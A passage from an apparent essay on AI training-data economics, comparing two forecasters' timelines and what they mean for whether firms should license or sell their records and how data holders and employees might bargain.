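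A slow job-learning stage would also give some warning. An AI company that starts buying insurance files or recording claims handlers probably intends to automate insurance claims, and the purchases involve too many people to stay secret for long. California already requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Governments could ask for more detail, such as which occupations the data covers. In Davidson's case, the warning might come only months before the AI.

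### What data holders can charge

The dates also affect whether a firm should sell its records outright or license them. Suppose an engineering firm could license its project files for $2 million a year from the start of 2027 until AI no longer needs them. Ignoring interest, the licence would bring in $8 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2042. If an AI company offered $12 million for permanent rights, the firm should accept if it believes Davidson's dates and refuse if it believes Reed's.

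But the yearly price wouldn't stay constant. According to Davidson, AI companies could afford to pay far more once they had efficient learners. Prices might therefore peak shortly before the data loses its value, so firms could gain by waiting to sell but lose out if they waited slightly too long. An efficient learner also needs records from fewer firms, which would weaken the bargaining position of sellers without unique data.

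If Reed's dates are right, data holders have time to organise. Hospitals or small manufacturers could pool their records, negotiate together and insist on a share of later revenue instead of a single payment. Employees could bargain too. Their employer may own the files and screen recordings, but an AI that learns like an apprentice also needs experienced employees to explain their decisions. Those employees could ask for job guarantees or a share of the proceeds first.
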